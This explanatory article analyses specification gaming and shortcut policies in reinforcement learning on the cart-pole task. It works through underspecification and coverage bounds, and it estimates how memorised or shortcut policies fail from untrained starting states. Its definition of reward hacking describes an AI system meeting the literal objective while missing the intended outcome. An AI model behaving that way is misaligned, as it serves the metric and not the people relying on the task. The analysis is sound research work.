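# Specification gaming and shortcuts in control policies trained from a narrow set of starting states

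## The cart-pole task and what training from one starting state means

A control policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. In reinforcement learning, a program finds such a rule by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting the rule to get more reward in later attempts. Engineers often do this in simulation, where every attempt begins from a state that they choose or that the simulator draws at random. With only one or a few starting states, training covers a small part of the situations the policy could meet. The policy can then score perfectly in training and fail in situations only slightly different from those it was trained on.

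Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. A shortcut is a decision rule that gives the right actions in the states a policy reached in training but relies on a regularity that does not hold outside them. Both can occur in policies trained from a narrow set of starting states. The cart-pole task, in which a simulated cart must keep a pole upright, is small enough to show both with exact numbers.

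### The cart, the pole and the rules

The cart runs along a short, straight track. A hinge joins the bottom of the pole to the cart, and the pole can tip only left or right along the track. No motor drives the hinge, so a controller can influence the pole only by moving the cart. Four numbers describe the system's state: the cart's position x, measured from the middle of the track; the cart's velocity; the pole's angle θ from the vertical; and the pole's angular velocity. In a simulation without random disturbances, these four numbers and the later pushes on the cart determine everything that happens next.

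At each step the controller must push the cart left or right, always with the same force. Anderson explicitly rules out a push of zero in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (1987). Selfridge, Sutton and Barto point out in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985) that, because of this, even a pole that starts upright and motionless won't stay that way for long. Under the standard equations of motion, one push to the right from rest gives the cart a velocity of about 0.2 m/s and sets the pole tipping to the left at about 17 degrees per second. The controller therefore has to correct continually. When Anderson chose pushes at random, the pole stayed up for about 12 steps on average, or roughly a quarter of a second.

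Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documentation page gives the rules for a widely used version of the task. Gymnasium is an open-source library of simulated environments for reinforcement learning. The physical constants in this version match those in the C program that Anderson wrote for his experiments. A later Rust program on docs.rs, a documentation site, also uses them, with a comment that they are identical to Gymnasium's.

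| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Push | 10 N, to the left or to the right |
| Time step | 0.02 s, or 50 pushes a second |
| Mass of the cart | 1.0 kg |
| Mass of the pole | 0.1 kg |
| Half-length of the pole | 0.5 m |
| Gravity | 9.8 m/s² |
| Failure | Cart more than 2.4 m from the middle, or pole more than 12° from vertical |
| Reward | 1 for every step, including the step on which the system fails |
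| Time limit | 500 steps (10 s); 200 steps (4 s) in the older version |
| Start | Each of the four state variables uniformly random between −0.05 and 0.05 |

*Genetic Reinforcement Learning for Neurocontrol Problems* (Whitley, Dominic and colleagues, 1993) lists the pole's length as 0.5 m, whereas Selfridge and colleagues describe a 1 m pole. The two descriptions agree if 0.5 m is the distance from the hinge to the pole's centre of mass, which is how the code on docs.rs labels it. Gymnasium's track is frictionless, while the 1985 simulation included a little friction at the cart and at the pole.

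The angle is in radians, so a starting value of 0.05 is a lean of just under 3 degrees, about a quarter of the lean that counts as failure. For the cart's position, 0.05 is 5 cm on a track that extends 2.4 m to either side. Starting states in the standard version therefore vary somewhat in angle but hardly at all in position.

### Why the task became a standard test

Researchers have used learning machines to balance poles since at least the 1960s. In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers described BOXES, a program that divided the possible states into regions and learned which push to make in each. It learned only from failure, when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983), Barto, Sutton and Anderson applied two simple neuron-like units to the problem. One learned to associate states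 with pushes, and the other learned to evaluate states, which gave the first more information than the failure signal alone. Gymnasium's environment follows their version of the task.

The problem suited this research because its feedback is so poor. A failure usually comes after a long run of pushes, and nothing shows which of them caused it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and Barto and colleagues argued that units inside a larger learning network face problems at least as difficult as this version of pole balancing. The cart-pole is also unstable in the way that many real machines are, and Anderson gives two-legged walking and the aiming of a rocket thruster as examples. It takes little computation to simulate, with four numbers to track and two actions to choose between. It became common enough that Brownlee (2005), in *The Pole Balancing Problem*, called it a "pseudo-standard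 benchmark problem".

The task is also useful for studying shortcuts because it has a simple general solution that a small network can represent. Anderson notes that within 12 degrees of the vertical, a linear function of the four state variables is enough to choose successful pushes. A policy can multiply each variable by a weight, add the results, and push right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative. If a trained policy works from the centre of the track but fails elsewhere, the difficulty of the task is therefore a poor explanation, at least for states well inside the limits.

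### Policies, episodes and the training objective

An episode is one attempt, from the starting state until the system fails or reaches the time limit. The policy, usually written π, chooses the push at every step. It may be deterministic, so that the same state always produces the same push, or give only the probability of each push, as Anderson's network did. The reward is the number the learning program receives after each step.

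The start-state distribution, written ρ₀, is the probability distribution from which the simulator draws each episode's first state. It is part of the training set-up, not the physics, and researchers have chosen very different distributions for the same cart and pole. Gymnasium uses the small box of values around the centre given above. Anderson's program draws the cart's position from the whole track and the pole's angle from the whole permitted 24-degree span, with cart velocities up to 1.5 m/s and angular velocities up to about 2 radians per second in either direction. Gymnasium's box has about 1/240,000 of the volume of Anderson's in the four state variables. Selfridge and colleagues began every trial from one state, with the cart at rest in the middle of the track and the pole upright and still.

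With these terms, the training objective is the expected total reward of an episode:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ], where s₀ ~ ρ₀

Here s₀ is the first state, r₁ is the reward for the first step, and n is the number of steps the episode lasts. E is the average over starting states drawn from ρ₀ and over any randomness in the policy's choices. Training searches for the policy with the highest J. Since every step on the cart-pole earns a reward of 1, the sum in the brackets is n, and J is the average episode length, which is at most 500 steps.

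It helps to separate the policy's performance from the choice of starts. Let V(π, s) be the expected number of steps that policy π lasts when the episode begins in state s. Then

J(π) = E[V(π, s₀)], where s₀ ~ ρ₀

so the objective is a weighted average of performance from different starts, and ρ₀ supplies the weights. If ρ₀ never produces a certain starting state, performance from that start has a weight of zero. The policy's action in that state can still affect the score, but only if some episode that began elsewhere passes through it.

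Now suppose that ρ₀ puts all its probability on a single state c. There is nothing left to average over except the policy's own randomness, and the objective becomes

J(π) = V(π, c)

In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, c is the state in which all four variables are zero. If the policy is also deterministic, every episode is identical, so J is the length of a single episode, with no expectation to take. A policy that sometimes pushes at random, as many do while they are still learning, produces different paths, but they all start at c.

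Training from one starting state can happen by accident. In Gymnasium, a program starts each episode with a reset command and can pass it a seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random draws. The documentation shows a reset with seed 123 and the start range widened to ±0.1, which puts the cart about 3.6 cm from the middle and leans the pole about 3.2 degrees. A training program that passes this seed and range at every reset will begin every episode in exactly that state, even though the environment nominally has random starts. If the program passes the seed only at the first reset, later resets continue the random sequence and draw new states.

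Even without a fixed seed, a policy's score from one starting state depends on that state as well as on the policy. Whitley and colleagues trained networks by repeatedly selecting and recombining the better ones, and they noticed that a lucky or unlucky starting state could bias a network's ranking relative to the others.

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. The simplest case on the cart-pole is a change in ρ₀ alone, which a tester can make in Gymnasium by passing wider bounds to the reset command. The physics can also change. Selfridge and colleagues made the pole ten times heavier and, in another task, replaced the equal pushes with 12 N one way and 8 N the other. Changing the starting state is a cleaner test of a shortcut, because the correct push in any given state stays the same as in training.

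### The intended task and the trained one

A designer's goal for a pole-balancing controller is broader than any of these formulas. The controller should keep the pole up for as long as needed, starting from any recoverable state, meaning any state from which some sequence of pushes would keep the cart and the pole within their limits.

Some states are unrecoverable, and failures from them should not count against a policy. If the cart is 1 cm from the end of its permitted range and moving outward at 1.5 m/s, it will leave that range within one time step whichever way the controller pushes. Anderson's wide distribution includes some starts like this. But the recoverable region extends far beyond the few centimetres and degrees in which Gymnasium's episodes begin, and a single start is only one point in it.

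The time limit narrows the objective in a second way. A cart that drifts away from the middle at an average of 0.2 m/s is 2 m out after 10 seconds, still inside the limit, so its policy gets the full 500, the same as a policy that holds the cart in the middle indefinitely. If the drift continued, the cart would reach the end of the permitted track two seconds later. Earlier researchers used longer tests. Selfridge and colleagues required 10,000 steps without failure, a little over three minutes, and Whitley and colleagues stopped training only when a network had lasted 120,000 steps, or 40 minutes. A steady drift at that speed would fail both tests. But a longer limit doesn't fix the narrow start, because a policy can balance for 40 minutes from c without ever coming near the end of the track or a large angle.

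Gymnasium also offers a reward closer to the original failure signal, in which each ordinary step earns 0 and the step on which the system fails earns −1. Under this reward too, every policy that reaches the time limit earns the highest possible total, 0, whether its cart is stationary or about to run off the track. Anderson wrote that the task itself has no unique solution, and that any path that stays out of the forbidden regions is acceptable.

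With one starting state and a limit of 500 steps, a policy fully meets the training objective if it runs for 10 seconds from c without failing. Its behaviour with the cart a metre to the right, or with the pole leaning by 5 degrees, affects its score only if its path from c reaches such a state.

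## Why one starting state leaves behaviour elsewhere undetermined

When every episode begins at c, the objective J(π) = V(π, c) has no term for any other start. This doesn't by itself show that a trained policy will fail elsewhere, because the path from c might teach it everything it needs. The argument that training leaves behaviour elsewhere undetermined takes five steps:

1. A policy's reward depends only on the states it visits.
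2. With one start, and with dynamics and actions that are nearly deterministic, those states form a thin set around a single path.
3. Many policies choose the same actions on that set and different actions off it.
4. Training cannot rank policies that agree on every visited state.
5. Which of these policies training produces therefore depends on the network, the algorithm and chance.

The general name for this condition is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. They compare such a pipeline to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Their work concerns supervised learning, where a model learns from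 labelled examples. Control is more complicated because a policy's own actions determine which states it learns from.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best-scoring predictor has to rely on a misleading feature. Their example of structural failure is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The cart-pole with one start is underspecified instead. A policy that balances from every recoverable state also gets the maximum score from c, so training could return it, but it scores no higher than a policy that works only near the practised path.

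### The score and the gradient depend on visited states

To make the claim about reward exact, one can measure how much of its time a policy spends in each state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use the discounted state-visitation distribution:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + …]

Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the system is in state s after t steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights of all the states add up to 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a deterministic policy starts at c and never visits the same state twice. Then c has a weight of 1%, the state after 100 pushes has about 0.37%, and every state off the path has zero.

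The policy's discounted total reward is its average reward under these weights, divided by 1 − γ, so a state with zero weight contributes nothing to the total, whatever the policy would do there.

The same weights appear in the learning signal. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the total reward fastest. In the simplest kind of policy, a table holds a separate probability π(a|s) for each action a in each state s. For this case the gradient is

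∂V/∂π(a|s) = d(s) × Q(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward if the policy takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. If the policy never visits s, then d(s) is zero and so is the gradient, and training leaves the table's entries for that state as they were. If it visits s only rarely, the gradient is small and those entries change slowly.

A neural network uses the same weights to produce the action in every state, but training averages the gradient over visited states only. An update that improves the actions in those states therefore also changes the actions in unvisited states, and the reward does not measure whether those changes help.

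There are exceptions, but they don't establish the right action in unvisited states. Agarwal and colleagues analyse an objective with an extra term that penalises very small action probabilities in every state, visited or not. In an unvisited state, this term pushes the policy towards choosing all actions equally often, but it contains no information about which action is right. They also analyse the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to cancel d(s), so that rarely visited states improve as fast as common ones. That result excludes states that are unreachable from the start, and it assumes exact knowledge of how good each action is, which a training program normally has to estimate from visits.

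### How thin the set of visited states is

Over a full episode, a deterministic policy that starts at c acts in at most 500 states of a continuous four-dimensional space. But because of random pushes during learning, training also reaches states outside the finished policy's path. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) make this point in a footnote to *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. Even with one training seed, they put the number of states seen in training at the number of actions raised to the power of the episode's length, which is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ for two pushes and 500 steps.

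That figure counts possible sequences, and a training run samples very few of them. Zhang and colleagues trained on the cart-pole for 10,000 episodes, so they visited at most five million states, even if every episode lasted 500 steps. That is still far more states than one path contains, which may partly explain why they saw no overfitting on the version with four state variables.

The location of those states matters more than their number. When Anderson pushed the cart at random, the pole fell after about 12 steps, and even 12 pushes in one direction would move the cart less than 0.3 m from the centre. Early exploration from c therefore produces many states with a leaning pole but almost none with the cart a metre out. A half-trained policy that keeps the pole up but drifts will visit those outer states later. Whether it visits them often enough to learn from them depends on the run.

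*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives two examples of how poorly random actions can cover a state space. In the first, an agent starts at one end of a chain of states with the goal at the other, and in each state two of its three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. The second example has only two states, and the agent initially spends 80% of its time in one and 20% in the other. As it learns to do well in the first state, it visits the second less, until that share falls as low as one in ten million and its average reward stops improving for a very long time. Successful learning can therefore narrow the set of visited states after exploration has widened it.

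### Why policies that differ elsewhere can tie

If two deterministic policies both start at c and choose the same push in every state they reach during the episode, they follow the same path and earn the same rewards, even if one would recover from a 5-degree lean to the left and the other would make it worse. An algorithm that uses only these rewards cannot tell the two policies apart.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) describes exactly which policies tie for the lowest training cost in a simple class of systems. The state is a list of numbers x, the controller's action is u = Kx, and the next state is Ax + Bu, where A, B and K are matrices. The cost is the sum of the squared sizes of the states, so the aim is to bring the state to zero as quickly as possible. A controller has the lowest possible training cost if and only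 if it sends every training start to zero in one step. If the training starts don't span the whole state space, infinitely many controllers do this.

A system with two state variables illustrates this freedom. Suppose A and B are both the identity matrix and the controller is trained only from the state (1, 0). One family of controllers sets the first variable to zero in one step and, at each step, adds k times the second variable to that variable. From (1, 0) the second variable is always zero, so every value of k gives the same training cost. But from (0, 1), k = −1 brings the system to zero in one step, k = 0 leaves it at (0, 1), and k = 1 doubles the second variable at every step.

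Razin and colleagues prove that, in a system like this one, policy gradient starting from a controller of all zeros ends at k = 0. The second variable is zero along every training path, so training never changes the controller's response to it.

The result depends on what the designer penalises. Razin and colleagues assume no penalty on control effort, and they note that adding one may remove the tie by leaving a single best controller. The cart-pole has no such penalty, and its time limit creates further ties between policies that take completely different paths from c.

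The cart-pole's instability helps break these ties. If two runs with identical pushes differ slightly in the pole's angle, the difference grows more than twentyfold in a second. A random push during training takes the pole off its usual path, and a policy that responds badly will soon drop it and lose reward. Training therefore distinguishes between policies that act the same on the ideal path but respond differently to small deviations from it.

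Instability only partly corrects the argument. It needs some error to amplify, and a deterministic simulation with a deterministic policy has none. It also applies much more to the pole's lean than to the cart's position. On a frictionless track the physics is the same a metre from the centre as in the middle, so a displaced cart doesn't move further out on its own, whereas a leaning pole falls further. A policy can ignore the cart's position without doing any worse until the cart nears the end of the track. Instability is therefore a good reason to expect correct responses to small leans, but not to large displacements of the cart.

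### What decides between tied policies

If several policies have the same score, something else in the training process must determine which one it produces. To test how much such factors matter, D'Amour and colleagues trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing only choices that should be irrelevant, such as the random seed. The models scored about the same on ordinary test data, but their results varied on stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary test data doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues treat this variation as the sign of underspecification, because a structural conflict would give identically trained models the same defect.

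In a 2026 post, the AI alignment research group Geodesic used a toy model to show one way chance can have lasting effects. The group simulated a policy with three actions, two of which earned the same high reward. The update to each action's parameter is proportional to the action's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The two good actions have the same advantage, so the one that starts out more probable gets the larger update and its lead grows. When both started out equally probable and the program estimated the gradient from a few samples, the first samples could determine which action the policy ended up favouring.

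Geodesic also simulated internal strategies that behaved identically in training but differently outside it. Three runs that started with different mixtures of these strategies had the same training curves but performed differently under new conditions. The group presents the model as an aid to intuition and doesn't claim that it proves anything about real systems. For a control policy, it illustrates how chance differences early in training can determine which of several equally rewarded strategies the policy learns.

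The choice of algorithm can matter too. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares four algorithms that all reach a perfect score on the standard cart-pole. On 576 variants with different masses, pole lengths, forces and gravity, PPO fully solved 61% and TRPO 56%, while DQN and ARS did clearly worse. The variants change the physics rather than the starting state, and some may be hard for any controller, so the comparison supports only the general point that algorithms with equal training scores can perform very differently under other conditions.

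Training from a single start can still produce a policy that acts well from other starts. Razin and colleagues give an example in which the system, without control input, moves from the training start through every direction of the state space in turn. Policy gradient then reaches the lowest training cost and produces a controller that also acts well from starts not used in training. They measure this controller's excess cost from those starts as a fraction of the excess cost of a controller that has learned nothing about them. With five state variables, they prove that this fraction is at most 0.64 for 5-step episodes, and their formula gives a limit below 0.006 for 100-step episodes. They also prove a weaker result for systems with randomly drawn dynamics, that one gradient step from one start brings some improvement from other starts.

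Experiments by Razin and colleagues extend this to neural networks. They trained one network to bring a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there, and another to steer a simulated quadcopter to a target position. Each had only a few training starts, yet did almost perfectly from unseen starts lower down. The researchers also deliberately trained networks that did well from the training starts and badly from the unseen ones, which showed that success from the training starts did not determine behaviour elsewhere. They suggest that ordinary training carried over to the lower starts because an untrained controller lets the pendulum or quadcopter fall, so the first training episodes pass through lower states.

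Favouring simple policies in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour in other states if "simple" means having small weights. In Razin and colleagues' linear systems, among the controllers with the lowest training cost, the one with the smallest weights does nothing in directions that training didn't cover. Policy gradient did better in their single-start example because it didn't converge to that controller.

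Restricting the form of the policy can help. A linear cart-pole policy has only four weights, so the weights it learns from small leans of the pole also determine its response to somewhat larger ones. But if the cart hardly moves in training, the weight on its position is only loosely constrained, and even a linear policy can respond wrongly to changes in position.

### Measuring how well the starts cover the states

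Kakade and Langford proposed a way to separate the starting states used in training from those that matter in use. They assume that training can begin from states drawn from any distribution the designer chooses, called a restart distribution. This is a weaker requirement than full knowledge of the dynamics, but a real machine may not meet it if nobody can put the machine back into a chosen state. They argue for a fairly uniform distribution because the ordinary objective is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", and those states may be necessary for good performance.

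Agarwal and colleagues measure the coverage of a training distribution ρ₀ with the distribution mismatch coefficient:

M = max over all states s of d*(s) / ρ₀(s)

Here d* is the state-visitation distribution of an optimal policy π* started from the states that matter in use. If π* spends 5% of its time in a state where 1% of training episodes begin, the ratio for that state is 5. M is the largest such ratio, so a single neglected state can make it large.

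Kakade and Langford prove a bound that contains this ratio:

V(π*, ρ) − V(π, ρ) ≤ ε × M / (1 − γ)²

The left side is how far the trained policy π falls short of the optimal one in use. Here ρ is the distribution of starting states in use, and V(π, ρ) is the average discounted reward from those states. The amount π could still gain in training is the best advantage available in each state, averaged over the states π visits from ρ₀, and ε is an upper limit on this amount. The factor (1 − γ)² accounts for errors that build up over many steps. If M is finite, a policy with almost nothing left to gain in training must also be nearly optimal in use.

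With a single start, ρ₀(s) is zero everywhere except at c. The optimal policy has to pass through other states, so M is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however small ε becomes. A sharper version of the bound replaces ρ₀(s) with d(s), the share of time that the trained policy spends in s, and has one fewer factor of 1 − γ. d(s) is positive at every state the policy visits on its way from c. But the bound is still infinite if the policy is ever used from a starting state off that path, because the optimal policy visits that state and d is zero there.

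A policy can still succeed when the coefficient M is infinite. M is infinite even when the test begins at c, and a policy that balances perfectly from c has no shortfall there.

Even a finite M can give a bound too loose to be useful. The theorems apply to a finite number of states, which cart-pole would have if each of its four variables were divided into 10 intervals, making 10,000 cells. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that uniform starts limit this kind of mismatch to the number of states, here 10,000. With γ = 0.99, the bound then multiplies ε by 100 million. At this discount, a reward of 1 per step adds up to at most 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below one millionth. The bound shows what a guarantee depends on, but it can't be used to estimate how well a particular policy will do.

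Agarwal and colleagues prove a more direct result for policies with separate parameters for each state. If every state has some chance of being the start, gradient ascent with exact gradients and small enough steps approaches the best possible performance from every state. They leave open whether the same holds when some states can never be the start.

Spreading out the starting states can also hurt performance. When a policy is free to choose any action in any state, one policy can be optimal from every start, but a small network may not be able to represent it. Kakade and Langford warn that, within a restricted class of policies, the one that is best under uniform starts may perform poorly from the starts that matter.

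## A worked example: four ways to balance the pole from the centre

The cart-pole's equations of motion are simple enough that we can estimate on paper how long a rule would last from a given start. The four rules compared here are a memorised sequence of pushes, a rule that uses the cart's velocity in place of the pole's, a rule that ignores the cart, and a rule that uses all four state variables. All but the second can last the full 500 steps from c, the state with the cart at rest in the middle and the pole upright and still. Their performance differs greatly when they start from other states.

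### The equations near the upright position

Gymnasium's source code contains the equations of motion, and the GitHub user jeremybk21 (2023) published a copy of it adapted to accept pushes of any strength. Let M be the mass of the cart, m the mass of the pole, l half the pole's length and g gravity. F is the push in newtons, positive to the right, and θ is positive when the pole leans right. One prime marks a rate of change, so θ' is the pole's angular velocity, and two primes mark an acceleration. The code first computes an intermediate quantity T and then the two accelerations:

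T = (F + m l θ'² sin θ) / (M + m)

θ'' = (g sin θ − T cos θ) / (l × (4/3 − m cos² θ / (M + m)))

x'' = T − m l θ'' cos θ / (M + m)

For small angles in radians, sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1. Even at the 12-degree limit the first approximation is off by less than 1% and the second by just over 2%. The term with θ'² is tiny next to a 10 N push and can be dropped. With Gymnasium's constants, the denominator of the second equation becomes 0.5 × (4/3 − 0.1/1.1) = 0.621, and the equations reduce to

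θ'' = 15.78θ − 1.463F

x'' = 0.976F − 0.717θ

This step is called linearisation because each acceleration is now a weighted sum. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare begin their cart-pole controller design the same way, and the resulting controller is meant for starts near the upright position.

In the first equation, gravity gives a pole leaning at 12 degrees an angular acceleration of 3.3 rad/s², and a push gives it 14.6 rad/s². A push in the right direction is therefore more than four times as strong as gravity anywhere inside the limits. Neither equation contains x or x', so the cart's position and any steady speed don't affect how the pole moves.

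Except where a source is named, the growth rates and failure times below are estimates calculated from these two linear equations, not simulator results. Most also assume that a rapid series of left and right pushes acts like its average force, which is less accurate when the errors are smaller than the effect of one push.

### Why the two velocities carry nearly the same information

Multiplying the second equation by 1.5 and adding it to the first cancels the push:

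θ'' + 1.5x'' = 14.7θ

Each push, in either direction, changes the pole's angular velocity by −1.5 times the change in the cart's velocity. A one-step push to the right adds 0.195 m/s to the cart's velocity and subtracts 0.293 rad/s from the pole's angular velocity. These two effects cancel in the sum θ' + 1.5x', so only the pole's lean can change it.

The sum θ' + 1.5x' starts at zero when the system starts from rest at c. After that, it equals 14.7 times the accumulated lean, which is the angle summed over time with leans to the left counted as negative. A policy that balances tightly rocks the pole from side to side, so the accumulated lean stays small and θ' stays close to −1.5x'. An average lean of 0.01 rad, or about half a degree, would take a full second to shift the sum by 0.147 rad/s, which is half as much as a single push changes θ'.

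Two inputs are collinear when one is a fixed multiple of the other. On the practised path the two velocities are nearly collinear, with θ' close to −1.5x', so a learning program gets almost no evidence about how to divide a response between them. If a policy adds k₂x' to k₄θ' when it chooses a push, the total is close to (k₂ − 1.5k₄)x'. Any two weights that give the same value of k₂ − 1.5k₄ therefore produce almost the same behaviour on this path.

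The same ratio appears in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026), which models the pole as a point mass on a weightless rod. In that model, a push changes the two velocities in a ratio that depends only on the rod's length, not on either mass or the motor's strength. Gymnasium's pole has its mass spread along its length but responds like a point mass on a 2/3 m rod, which gives the factor of 1.5. The sign depends on the direction in which the angle is measured.

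The relation is much weaker for slow movements, because gravity has time to act between changes of direction. The angular velocity is −1.48 times the cart's velocity if the cart and pole sway together five times a second, but only −0.60 times if they sway once every two seconds. The relation fails completely when the cart drifts at a steady speed under an upright pole, because x' is nonzero and θ' is zero.

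Gymnasium's ordinary random starts weaken the collinearity slightly. The simulator draws the two velocities independently from −0.05 to 0.05, so θ' + 1.5x' can start up to 0.125 rad/s from zero, which is less than half the effect of one push. A fixed start at c removes this difference.

### A memorised sequence of pushes

An open-loop sequence is a fixed list of actions carried out without looking at the state. Recording the pushes that any successful deterministic policy makes in one run from c gives such a sequence. In a deterministic simulation, replaying the list from c reproduces the policy's path and its score of 500 steps.

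Brownlee describes a similar variant of pole balancing in which the controller receives no inputs and every trial starts with the cart at position 0 and the pole vertical. He presents it as a harder version of the problem because the controller has to work out where the cart and the pole are. With a fixed start and no disturbances, however, a controller could also succeed by learning a fixed list of actions.

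To see what happens from another start, compare two runs with the same pushes. Subtracting one equation of motion from the other removes F, and the difference δ between the two angles obeys

δ'' = 15.78δ

The square root of 15.78 is 3.97, so after a short time the difference grows in proportion to e^(3.97t), where t is in seconds. If the runs differ only in the starting angle, by δ₀, the exact solution is δ₀ cosh(3.97t). The practised path stays near the vertical, so the pole falls roughly when the difference reaches the 12-degree limit, or 0.209 rad.

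A starting error of 0.01 rad reaches that size in 0.94 s, or about 47 steps. An error of 0.000001 rad takes 3.26 s, or about 163 steps. Gymnasium advances the system in 0.02 s steps using Euler's method, which makes errors grow a little more slowly than in continuous time. With this correction, the pole falls at about step 49 in the first case and step 170 in the second.

Each tenfold gain in precision therefore adds only about 30 steps. For the replay to last all 500 steps, the start would have to match to within about 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ rad, which is comparable to the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic. Even doing the same calculations in a different order might break the replay.

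Most starts in Gymnasium's standard range are far worse than this. If all four variables begin at 0.05, the pole falls at about step 24. From a lean of 0.15 rad (8.6 degrees), it falls at about step 11. Random starts from the standard range or random pushes during training would expose the memorised sequence almost at once.

Changing only the cart's starting position would not expose the list. Since the cart's position, x, doesn't appear in the equations, a cart that starts at rest 1.5 m from the middle follows the practised path shifted by 1.5 m. The list still lasts 500 steps if that path never moves more than 0.9 m towards the nearer end of the track. A steady extra velocity doesn't disturb the pole either, but it moves the cart towards one end of the track.

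A network that observes the state can behave much like the list if it has learned the correct pushes only for the exact states on the path. Each state then acts as a label for the next push.

### Cart velocity in place of pole velocity

A simple way to react to the pole is to push right when θ + kθ' is positive and left when it is negative. This sum is the angle the pole would reach in k seconds if it kept turning at its present rate. The examples below use k = 0.25 s. This is close to 1/3.97 s, the value at which a pole swinging back towards the vertical needs almost no average push to arrive there and stop.

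Because θ' is close to −1.5x' near the practised path, a policy could use the cart's velocity instead of the pole's. It would push right when θ − 1.5kx' is positive and left when it is negative. Over the first few pushes from c, this rule gives nearly the same actions as the rule that uses the pole's velocity.

The pushes keep θ − 1.5kx' near zero, so on average θ equals 1.5kx'. Substituting this into the equation θ'' + 1.5x'' = 14.7θ gives

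θ'' + θ'/k = 14.7θ

Solutions have the form e^(rt), with r² + r/k = 14.7. For k = 0.25 s, the two values of r are 2.32 and −6.32 per second, so one part of an error shrinks quickly while the other grows, more slowly than under the memorised sequence but still fast enough to drop the pole.

The mistake is clearest when the cart is moving and the pole is upright and still. If the cart starts 1.5 m to the right of the middle and moves further right at 0.3 m/s, the rule pushes it left, as it would to catch a pole turning left at 0.45 rad/s. The push tips the pole right, and the pole passes 12 degrees at about step 30, when the cart has barely moved. A start with the cart at rest and a lean of 0.15 rad fails at about step 35, and a start with all four variables at 0.05 fails at about step 43.

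From c the fall takes longer. A single push changes θ − 1.5kx' by 0.073 rad, equivalent to 4 degrees of lean. While errors are smaller than that, full-strength pushes don't act like a smooth average force, and the errors grow more slowly than 2.3 per second. A rough estimate that allows for this suggests that the rule would keep the pole up from c for more than 200 steps, the older episode length, but fewer than 500. The shortcut therefore fails in long episodes even when they always begin in the same state, because the relation the rule relies on breaks down as errors accumulate.

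A policy might rely on the cart's velocity only in part. Suppose it takes a share p of its response from −1.5x' and the rest from θ'. The same substitution gives

θ'' + θ'/k = 14.7pθ

Errors grow for every positive p. With k = 0.25 s, the growth rate is 1.4 per second for p = 0.5 and 0.34 per second for p = 0.1. For p = 0.01 it is about 0.04 per second, so an error increases by less than half over a 10-second episode. Training for 500 steps from c can therefore rule out heavy reliance on the wrong velocity, but it does little to remove slight reliance.

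If p is negative, the equation has only decaying solutions. The policy then reacts to the cart's velocity with the opposite sign, which slows the cart. On the practised path, a weight with the harmful sign can be hard to tell from one with the helpful sign, because a change in the response to the pole's velocity makes up for the difference.

Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996), in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, found that a network could balance a single pole without learning to compute velocities. To force networks to compute them, they introduced a new fitness function, the score that decides which networks survive in an evolutionary search. Their result shows that keeping one pole up is weak evidence about what a controller has learned to measure, though it doesn't show that a network used the substitution described here.

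### Watching only the pole

The rule based on θ + kθ' keeps the pole up using only two of the four state variables, neither of which describes the cart. The pushes hold θ + kθ' near zero, so θ' ≈ −θ/k and the lean shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−t/k). With k = 0.25 s, the lean falls to less than 2% of its starting value in one second.

To straighten a pole that leans right, the controller has to drive the cart right, underneath it. Once the pole is upright, the rule doesn't respond to the speed the cart has picked up. On a frictionless track, the cart keeps that speed and the pole stays balanced.

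The earlier equation gives the final speed. Divided by 1.5, it shows that x' + θ'/1.5 increases at a rate of 9.8θ. Over the whole recovery the accumulated lean is close to kθ₀, where θ₀ is the starting angle, and at the end θ' is zero on average. The cart therefore settles at

V = x'₀ + θ'₀/1.5 + 9.8kθ₀

where x'₀ and θ'₀ are the two starting velocities. A larger k means a slower recovery, which gives the cart more time to pick up speed.

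From c all three terms are zero, so the estimated drift is zero and the rule earns 500 steps. In Gymnasium's standard range the worst case is a corner where all the signs agree. If all four variables start at 0.05, then

V = 0.05 + 0.033 + 0.1225 = 0.206 m/s

The cart starts 5 cm from the middle of the track and is about 2.1 m from it after 10 seconds, so it is still inside the 2.4 m limit when the episode ends. If the simulation continued, the cart would leave the track near step 571. More than half of the drift comes from the pole's starting angle, although the lean disappears in about a second. Across the standard starts, the typical drift (the standard deviation of V) is about 0.08 m/s, or 0.8 m over a full episode.

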